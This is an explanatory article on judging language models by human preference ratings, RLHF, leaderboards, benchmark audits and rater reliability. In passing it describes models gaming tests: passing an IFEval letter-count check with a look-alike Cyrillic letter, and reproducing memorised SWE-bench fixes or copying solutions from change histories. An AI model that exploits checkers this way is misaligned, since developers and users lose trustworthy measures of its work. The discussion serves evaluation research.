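# Human preference ratings as a measure of language model quality, and evaluation by effects on users

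## What is human preference evaluation?

Human preference evaluation means judging a language model by asking people which answers they like better. A person reads one or more answers to a prompt and rates them by choosing between two answers, giving a score, or giving a thumbs up or down. Developers use these preference ratings to train chatbots, and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots.

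*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives an example in which a user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One possible answer is blunt: the user will be fine, and should go through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer. It starts by reassuring the user that panic is a normal reaction, then suggests doing one quick practice run, choosing the one or two points the audience should remember, and resting.

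Both answers give much the same advice. Suppose a rater picks the warmer one. If the rater works for a developer, the vote becomes training data, and together with thousands of similar votes it makes the next version of the model more likely to open with sympathy. If the rater is visiting a comparison website and the answers came from two different models, the vote counts as a win for the model that gave the warmer answer.

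### From votes to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses votes to train a model that people like better. The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe in detail.

RLHF needs a model that can already answer questions. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" OpenAI therefore first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, which are answers written by contractors.

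OpenAI then had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so this was a quick way to collect pairs.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a second language model altered to output a single number. It takes a prompt and an answer as input, and training adjusts it to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred than to the ones they rejected. Training uses the raters' choices but not their reasons. The trained reward model can then score any number of answers that no person has read.

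The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake, this could push the model towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

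$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers that $\pi$ writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its score. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

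Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular and simpler method, uses the same kind of data but adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

### From votes to a score

Both the reward model and the leaderboard need a rule for turning wins and losses into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of item $i$ beating item $j$ depends only on the gap between their strengths:

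$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores should each win 50% of comparisons. If one answer scores 1.4 and another 1.0, the gap is 0.4. Since $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, the higher-scoring answer should win about $1/(1 + 0.67)$, or 60%, of comparisons. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting estimates the unknown scores from the known votes. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. With a score gap of 0.4, the loss is 0.51 if the rater picked the higher-scoring answer and 0.91 if the rater picked the other one. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss.

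The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. Votes are also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer rather than a correct one, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

A leaderboard gives one score to a whole model instead of scoring a single answer. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million a little more than a year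 later. Each model's score summarizes its results on whatever prompts its voters chose.

Leaderboards usually print that number on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the expected result of player A against player B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of Bradley–Terry score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, and the gap of 0.4 equals about 70. A model with a 70-point lead should lose about four in ten comparisons. As an example of a large gap, OpenAI's contractors preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which would be a lead of about 300 points.

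(Elo is also the name of an updating procedure, in which every new result nudges the two players' ratings up or down. The outcome can depend on the order in which the results arrive. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, avoids this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all comparisons at once. Chatbot Arena had already made the same change.)

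### Who rates, and in what form

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and chose them with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that some of those guesses may have been wrong. They also say that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

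Unlike contractors, Arena's voters are anonymous, have no grading instructions, and vote on their own prompts, so they know what they were asking for. Expert raters are scarcer, but they can check claims that a lay reader has to take on trust. Chiang and colleagues used expert ratings to check the crowd's votes. A product's own users can also be raters. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked them to choose one, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These users have a real stake in the answer, but those who respond may not be typical of all users.

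Pairwise comparison is the most common form of rating. Chiang and colleagues adopted it because it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric across many different people. Two people may score the same answer differently, one giving it four out of five and the other three, yet agree on which of two answers is better.

A comparison can also record how strong the preference is. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which raters placed each pair on an eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale had no midpoint, so raters could not record a tie. To train the reward model, Anthropic reduced the eight steps to a win or loss, which treated strong and slight preferences the same. Raters can also score single answers, as OpenAI's contractors did when they rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but developers more often use such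 scores for evaluation or as supplementary data. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the coarsest rating, a yes or no about one answer.

### Three meanings of quality

When the rater chooses the warmer reply to the panicking user, the vote shows only that this reader liked that reply more. Higher quality could also mean that the reply is correct or well made, for instance that one practice run really is better preparation than several, or that it leaves the user better off, with a decent night's sleep and a presentation that goes well. The vote doesn't establish either of these. A rater may know nothing about preparing talks, and even the user, who votes a few seconds after reading, has not yet given the presentation.

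A preference rating is therefore a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. Developers accept it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. RLHF adds a second proxy, since training maximises the reward model's prediction rather than the rater's actual judgment. In the InstructGPT work, this second step lost fairly little accuracy. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by other labelers, while two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

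Instructions can bring a rating closer to correctness or to benefit, up to a point. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Early on, it also asked them to mark answers as "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers, which a reader can't judge from the text alone. The word "helpful" is also ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, in which case their scores measure different things.

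The dispute over preference ratings is about how often the answers people like are also correct and good for them.

InstructGPT offers some early evidence that liking and correctness go together. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the contractors were told to take truthfulness into account and the models had also learned from hand-written demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, concludes that preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly.

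People sometimes approve of conversations that may not be good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the model. Among conversations with user feedback, these had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers inferred the potential for harm from transcripts and did not measure harm itself. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

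Both sides see some value in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many ratings express a genuine preference, but grant that they plausibly do when one answer is clearly better. The two sides disagree mostly about harder cases, where the rater cannot easily see the difference that matters.

### Human ratings in 2026

In 2022, human ratings were central to turning a raw language model into a chatbot. By 2026, developers also train on synthetic data, which other models write or grade, and on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as a unit test or a known answer. Some leave human ratings out of this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers didn't need a reward model, which would have added noise. *What Broke & Why* describes preference tuning as a stage that developers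 often skip when they train models for reasoning and agent work. Others combine verifiable rewards with preference tuning. DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on reasoning problems with checkable answers, then added reward models for general preferences in a final round.

Cost also favors language models over human raters. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. Yet he reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role. Outsiders can't easily tell how much human feedback goes into a given model. According to Lambert, no open model has yet been released with both its full human preference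 data and an account of how its developers collected it.

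## Is human judgement the only reliable signal?

Some people in the industry argue that neither automatic checks nor language-model graders can replace human ratings. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and expert-written data to AI developers, makes the case bluntly. Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken. Here's why frontier labs treat them as PR* claims that the leading laboratories leave benchmark scores to their marketing departments and steer by human evaluation instead, because people can judge nuance, creativity and wisdom. Surge profits if developers believe this, so the argument deserves a careful check. At full strength it has four premises:

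1. Much of what people want from a language model, such as a persuasive letter or an attractive web page, has no answer key.
2. Fixed tests contain errors, models soon reach the top of the scale, and developers learn to raise the score without making the model more useful.
3. Automatic judges offer no way out, because developers decide whether to trust a judge by checking how often it agrees with people.
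4. Models exist to be useful to people, and the user is the final authority on what is useful.

Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk given on behalf of Surge, comes close to concluding that human judgement is the only reliable signal of quality. He describes human ratings of answers as what everyone in the field ultimately cares about, and benchmarks as attempts to distil those ratings into something cheaper. A developer can then keep raising a benchmark score while human ratings stay flat or fall.

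### Work with and without an answer key

Mathematics and code are large exceptions to the claim that there is no answer key, and developers train on them with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at each problem. A program gives 1 to each attempt that passes its check and 0 to each that fails, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group:

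$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each passing attempt and −0.6 for each failing one. This calculation uses no human ratings and no reward model whose errors the model could exploit.

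If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward also depends only on what the program checks, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning can earn the full reward, as can working code that no colleague could read. And no program can check whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation has the right tone.

Some work that looks open-ended can be checked. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that an internal version of the model helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some pattern is bound to appear in it. Nobody had proved the result before, so there was no answer key, but researchers could verify the proof with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. People still had to judge whether the theorem was worth proving and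 whether its formal statement meant what they intended.

Rubrics make it possible to check work that has no single right answer. An expert lists what a good answer must do, and a grader, often a language model, marks each item as met or not. For the panicking user, one item might be "suggests at least one practice run" and another "doesn't invent details about the presentation". The share of items met can serve as a test score or a training reward.

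Surge itself uses this method. Its GDP.pdf benchmark tests models with questions about 100 professional documents and grades the answers against 1,275 criteria written by experts. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, reported that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got credit for 33.2% of tasks.

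A rubric replaces one vague question with many narrow ones, which graders find easier to answer consistently. But the expert who writes it has to decide in advance what matters. An answer gets no credit for a virtue the expert didn't foresee, and a clumsy answer may meet every item. Rubrics can also be wrong. Heiner describes how some criteria in the APEX benchmark contradict the files the model has to work from, so a model that reads the files correctly loses marks.

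Human judgement is the only reliable signal for taste and tone, but a program or a checklist can assess more of the other qualities than the first premise implies.

### How often fixed tests are wrong

Surge's claim that tests are full of mistakes is better supported. Some of Heiner's examples come from IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions. One of its prompts asks the model to repeat a text word for word and also translate it into Hindi. Another asks for a story that uses the letter "i" no more than once. The checker only counts the ordinary letter "i", so a model can pass by using the identical-looking Cyrillic letter instead, and it doesn't have to write a story. A model trained on this checker would be rewarded for the trick.

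Other checkers are too strict. Heiner says that on one task in a benchmark of office work, a small Claude model and a much stronger one both scored 20%. The weaker model had made real mistakes, while the stronger one had lost points mostly for writing phone numbers in a format that the checker didn't expect and the prompt hadn't specified.

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks in 2026 give a better idea of how common such faults are. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and the project's code and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious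 faults in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so any fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model had found hard, so the share in the whole benchmark may be much lower. The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, though OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Even 82 is enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

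Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some problems. The models had evidently seen those problems during training, so a higher score could reflect better memory.

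OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

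*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post describing an outside programmer's audit of the same benchmark, reports that 15–24% of cases were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it also counts tests lax enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

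These audits are strong evidence against trusting a check just because it is automatic, but weaker evidence for trusting people. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed every candidate problem to remove faulty tests, and dozens still got through. In the later audit, AI agents and engineers found many of the same faults.

Faults in a test are also easier to fix than faults in a rating. Once someone notices that a test requires a function name the task never mentioned, they can change that line. When a rater picks the wrong answer because it sounded confident, there is usually no record of the reason to inspect.

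Surge's own figures also need checking. One of its posts says that 30% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, are wrong. Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* makes the narrower claim that 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are *likely* wrong.

Heiner blames bad benchmarks on incentives and poor methods, and says the flaws are not intrinsic to all benchmarks. Good benchmarks are expensive. He estimates that a thousand coding tasks, each taking 60 hours of an engineer's time, would cost $15 million.

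### Expert grading at its best

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade as a whole. It gives as an example GDPval, a test of professional work that it published in 2025. This is the best form of human evaluation, and it is very different from having visitors to a comparison website click on the answer they prefer.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn rough notes and screenshots into a printable guide to handling reservations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by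 a human professional. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

A visitor to Arena can vote after a glance and never has to give a reason. An accountant with the source files is much more likely than the visitor to notice that a spreadsheet uses the wrong tax rate. The visitor's one advantage is having written the prompt, whereas a GDPval grader has to work out what someone else wanted.

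The written reasons also help developers see what to fix, which votes alone do not. According to these reasons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions.

Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, about the same rate as OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors. The tasks and rating methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but experts clearly still disagree. The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and that Grok's responses sometimes included its name. Unlike most real assignments, the tasks come with full instructions and allow no follow-up questions, and the graders judge documents that no client will use.

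Scores have risen quickly. In the original results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues reported a top score of about 74% in their poster *GDPval* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, in a table that doesn't identify the graders. A test that compares models with fixed human work can therefore reach a ceiling, as a coding test can. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with increasingly strong models as the baseline.

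The bigger obstacle is the time grading takes. With three samples per task and three graders per sample, each model requires 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model is roughly a year's work for one person.

### Judges that learn from people

The most recent results on GDPval's tasks come from LLM judges, language models that grade in place of humans. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. GDPval-AA began with a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a panel of judges.

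OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 Elo points on this version and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain no GDPval figure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, so the judges should prefer Astra's work to Sol's in about 44% of direct comparisons.

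Developers usually justify an LLM judge by how often it agrees with people. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading, although they trained an automatic grader that matched human experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts matched each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval's tasks to estimate the economic value of AI per unit of energy, relies on a small Gemini model that agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 85%.

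Agreement with human voters is a weak test of a judge, because a judge can do well by sharing their mistakes. Suppose voters compare 100 pairs of answers. The better answer looks more polished in 60 pairs and plainer in the other 40. Voters pick the better answer in all of the 60, but polish misleads them in half of the 40.

A perfect judge, which always picks the better answer, agrees with the voters on 80 of the 100 pairs. These are the 60 pairs where the better answer is also the more polished one, and 20 of the other 40. A judge that looks only at polish agrees with the voters on the same 60 pairs and on the remaining 20, which also makes 80. The two judges therefore score the same on agreement with voters, although the first is right about all 100 pairs and the second about only 60. If the voters pick the more polished but worse answer in 25 of the 40 pairs instead of 20, the perfect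 judge's agreement drops to 75 and the other judge's rises to 85.

A developer who trains a judge on these votes, or tries several judges and keeps the one that agrees with the votes most often, will tend to get one that favours polish. Collecting more votes averages out careless mistakes, which go in both directions, but makes the voters' shared preference for polish easier to learn. Any model then trained on the judge's scores is also rewarded for polish.

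LLM judges can add their own biases. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, written when GPT-4 was the usual judge, warned that a model could copy GPT-4's style without its accuracy, and so score better with GPT-4 but worse with human testers.

When questions have known answers, researchers can also check a judge's verdicts against those answers instead of against people's judgements. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took this approach to pairwise comparisons in general. They found that when correct answers are available, pairwise comparisons rank models in much the same order as accuracy does. This counts against the fear that comparisons mostly reward style. But comparisons can put models in the right order and still get many individual answers wrong, and the test can't be repeated directly where no correct answer exists.

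In some areas, such as literary writing, there may be no standard apart from readers' judgement. Heiner argues that language models don't have good taste in writing, and Surge's writing benchmark relies on blind comparisons by professional writers. The third premise is strongest for this kind of writing, but it is wrong as a general rule because judgements about mathematics, code and factual questions can be checked against something other than people's votes.

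### What the user can decide

Users notice things that benchmarks miss. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people about how they try out models. Of these, 82% had tested models informally on their own prompts, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media and nearly all worked in AI or other technical fields, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

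The survey also asked what people look for in an answer. The top response was correctness, at 92%, followed by clarity at 59% and fit with their own way of working at 41%. This is a problem for the claim that the user has the final say, because a user can want a correct answer and still approve of a wrong one. Someone who asks for a safe dose of a medicine has decided what the answer is for, but is asking because they don't know which doses are safe, and that depends on pharmacology.

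A user's judgement has much more authority on style and fit, but only for that user. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding problems to suit different kinds of programmer and had LLM judges compare two models' answers from each programmer's point of view. When the judges compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from a beginner's point of view, one model's win rate rose from 3% with the original prompts to 77% with the personalised ones. No real beginners took part, so the experiment can't show what beginners prefer, but it suggests that a single score for "what users want" can hide large differences between users.

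Users may also change their minds about an answer after acting on it, which is one reason to measure what happens to them afterwards as well as what they say at the time.

Human judgement probably can't be removed from evaluation. Even when a program assigns the rewards, somebody chose the problems, wrote the tests and decided that passing them mattered. But that doesn't make ratings the only signal. Once a sound set of mathematics problems exists, a developer can score millions of attempts without asking anyone which answer they like. Surge's rubric benchmark records experts' judgement once and reuses it for every model, which fits the claim that human judgement is necessary better than the claim that it is the only reliable signal.

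Even when an evaluation needs human judgement, a particular rating may be unreliable. An accountant who has spent an hour with the source files and a visitor who has skimmed two answers both use human judgement, but we have no reason to expect their ratings to be equally good.

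## How much of a rating reflects the quality of the answer?

More ratings average out careless mistakes, but not errors that most raters share, such as a liking for polish or a tendency to trust confident writing. A simple model shows the difference:

$$x_{ij} = q_j + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score that rater $i$ gives answer $j$, $q_j$ is the score the answer deserves, $b_j$ is a bias all raters share, and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's random error. Averaging $n$ independent ratings divides the typical random error by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $b_j$ unchanged.

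Suppose a mistaken answer deserves 40 out of 100, its confident tone adds 15 points, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 20 points. A single score will usually fall between 35 and 75. The average of 100 scores will almost always be within 4 points of 55, which is still about 15 points too high.

Researchers can check for random error by splitting their ratings in half and comparing the results. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people want chatbots to place advertisements in their answers, did this repeatedly, estimating people's preferences from each half. Reliability was 0.966 in one version of the test and 0.975 in the other, where 1 is perfect. There were therefore enough ratings to establish what these raters preferred as a group. But this check can't detect a bias shared by the whole group, because it would appear in both halves.

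### Asking the same person twice

Individual ratings are much less stable than group averages. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used stored details about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each person had an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite each time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

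Participants were more likely to repeat strong preferences than weak ones. They chose an answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". These figures are rough, since only 29 of the choices were "slightly better" and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, the difference is a reason to keep the strength of each preference in the training data, which Anthropic's early work did not do.

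People can be fairly consistent when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of paired answers on a five-point scale, then later rescored some of the pairs with the order reversed. Of the 24 repeated scores for overall similarity, 16 stayed the same and eight moved by one point.

The wording of the instructions matters too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. (These are values of kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

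### Do raters hold the preferences they report?

Sometimes a rater has no preference to report. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no view a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over several months. People with no view may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

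A rater can also form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who gave the same reply a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply was a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model. It can seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side each time. Such ratings still carry some information. If a person would pick answer A in three out of four contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

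Asking a rater the same question more than once can't reveal that raters interpret "helpful" differently, because each may apply their own interpretation consistently. A developer might mistake the disagreement for a difference in values and build a personalised model for each rater, when clearer instructions would have resolved it.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often ratings are unstable in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries chatted with language models and scored their answers out of 100. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical material, and 136 of these pairs (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. The two percentages are compatible only if the more consistent raters supplied most of the pairs.

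In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at 89 and then 15. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs that the rater had misunderstood the task or not paid attention, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

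These proportions describe cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They judged that nobody could for greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, so they put all 18 of those cases in the non-attitude group. Some of the swings may instead reflect the quality of the other answers, because PRISM participants saw up to four answers to their opening prompt and might give the same answer a lower score when the others were better.

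### Removing inconsistent raters

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of prompts, not of model answers. People rated how harmful each prompt was on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that 100 people had rated, and considered three of the pairs equivalent apart from their wording. For these three pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two prompts.

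In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. Alternatively, the rater may not have realised that the second request was dangerous, since maximising power sounds like a normal engineering goal. In that case, the rater lacked knowledge but may still have firm views about reactor sabotage.

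Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract describes the 13.2 points as the effect of removing raters, but its results section gives it as the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would then raise the average by about 6.6 points.)

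If inconsistency were purely random, the two groups should have had similar averages, so the gap between them is evidence of a systematic difference. It doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. A person who gave every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent, and someone who considers most prompts very harmful has little room to vary near the top of the scale, so the scale itself may explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for the full 18.6%.

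Developers can't easily avoid inconsistent ratings by choosing different raters. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, and the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. A developer would have to repeat some questions to find out whose answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

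They also limit their argument mainly to ambiguous, unfamiliar or value-laden judgements. They make an exception for answers that are clearly better, which fits the memory study's finding that "much better" choices were more stable. OpenAI's contractors often had an easy choice when they compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3. Raters who compare two leading models in 2026 probably see more pairs of answers that are close in quality.

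### Confidence and factual errors

A rater can hold a stable preference for an answer that is wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, investigated this with language models that are now obsolete. They asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claiming to be a person or to have abilities a chatbot lacks
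- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual mistakes
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. Four error types had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so the study provides little evidence of how much raters mind them.

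This result could mean that the people scoring quality noticed factual mistakes but didn't care much about them, or that they missed them. A second experiment suggests that raters miss mistakes, particularly in confident writing.

Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in different styles. For example, they told a model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, or to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers without seeing the instructions. Since style could also affect how many errors a model makes, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

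The crowdworkers found fewer factual mistakes overall than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual mistakes than answers in the normal style, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

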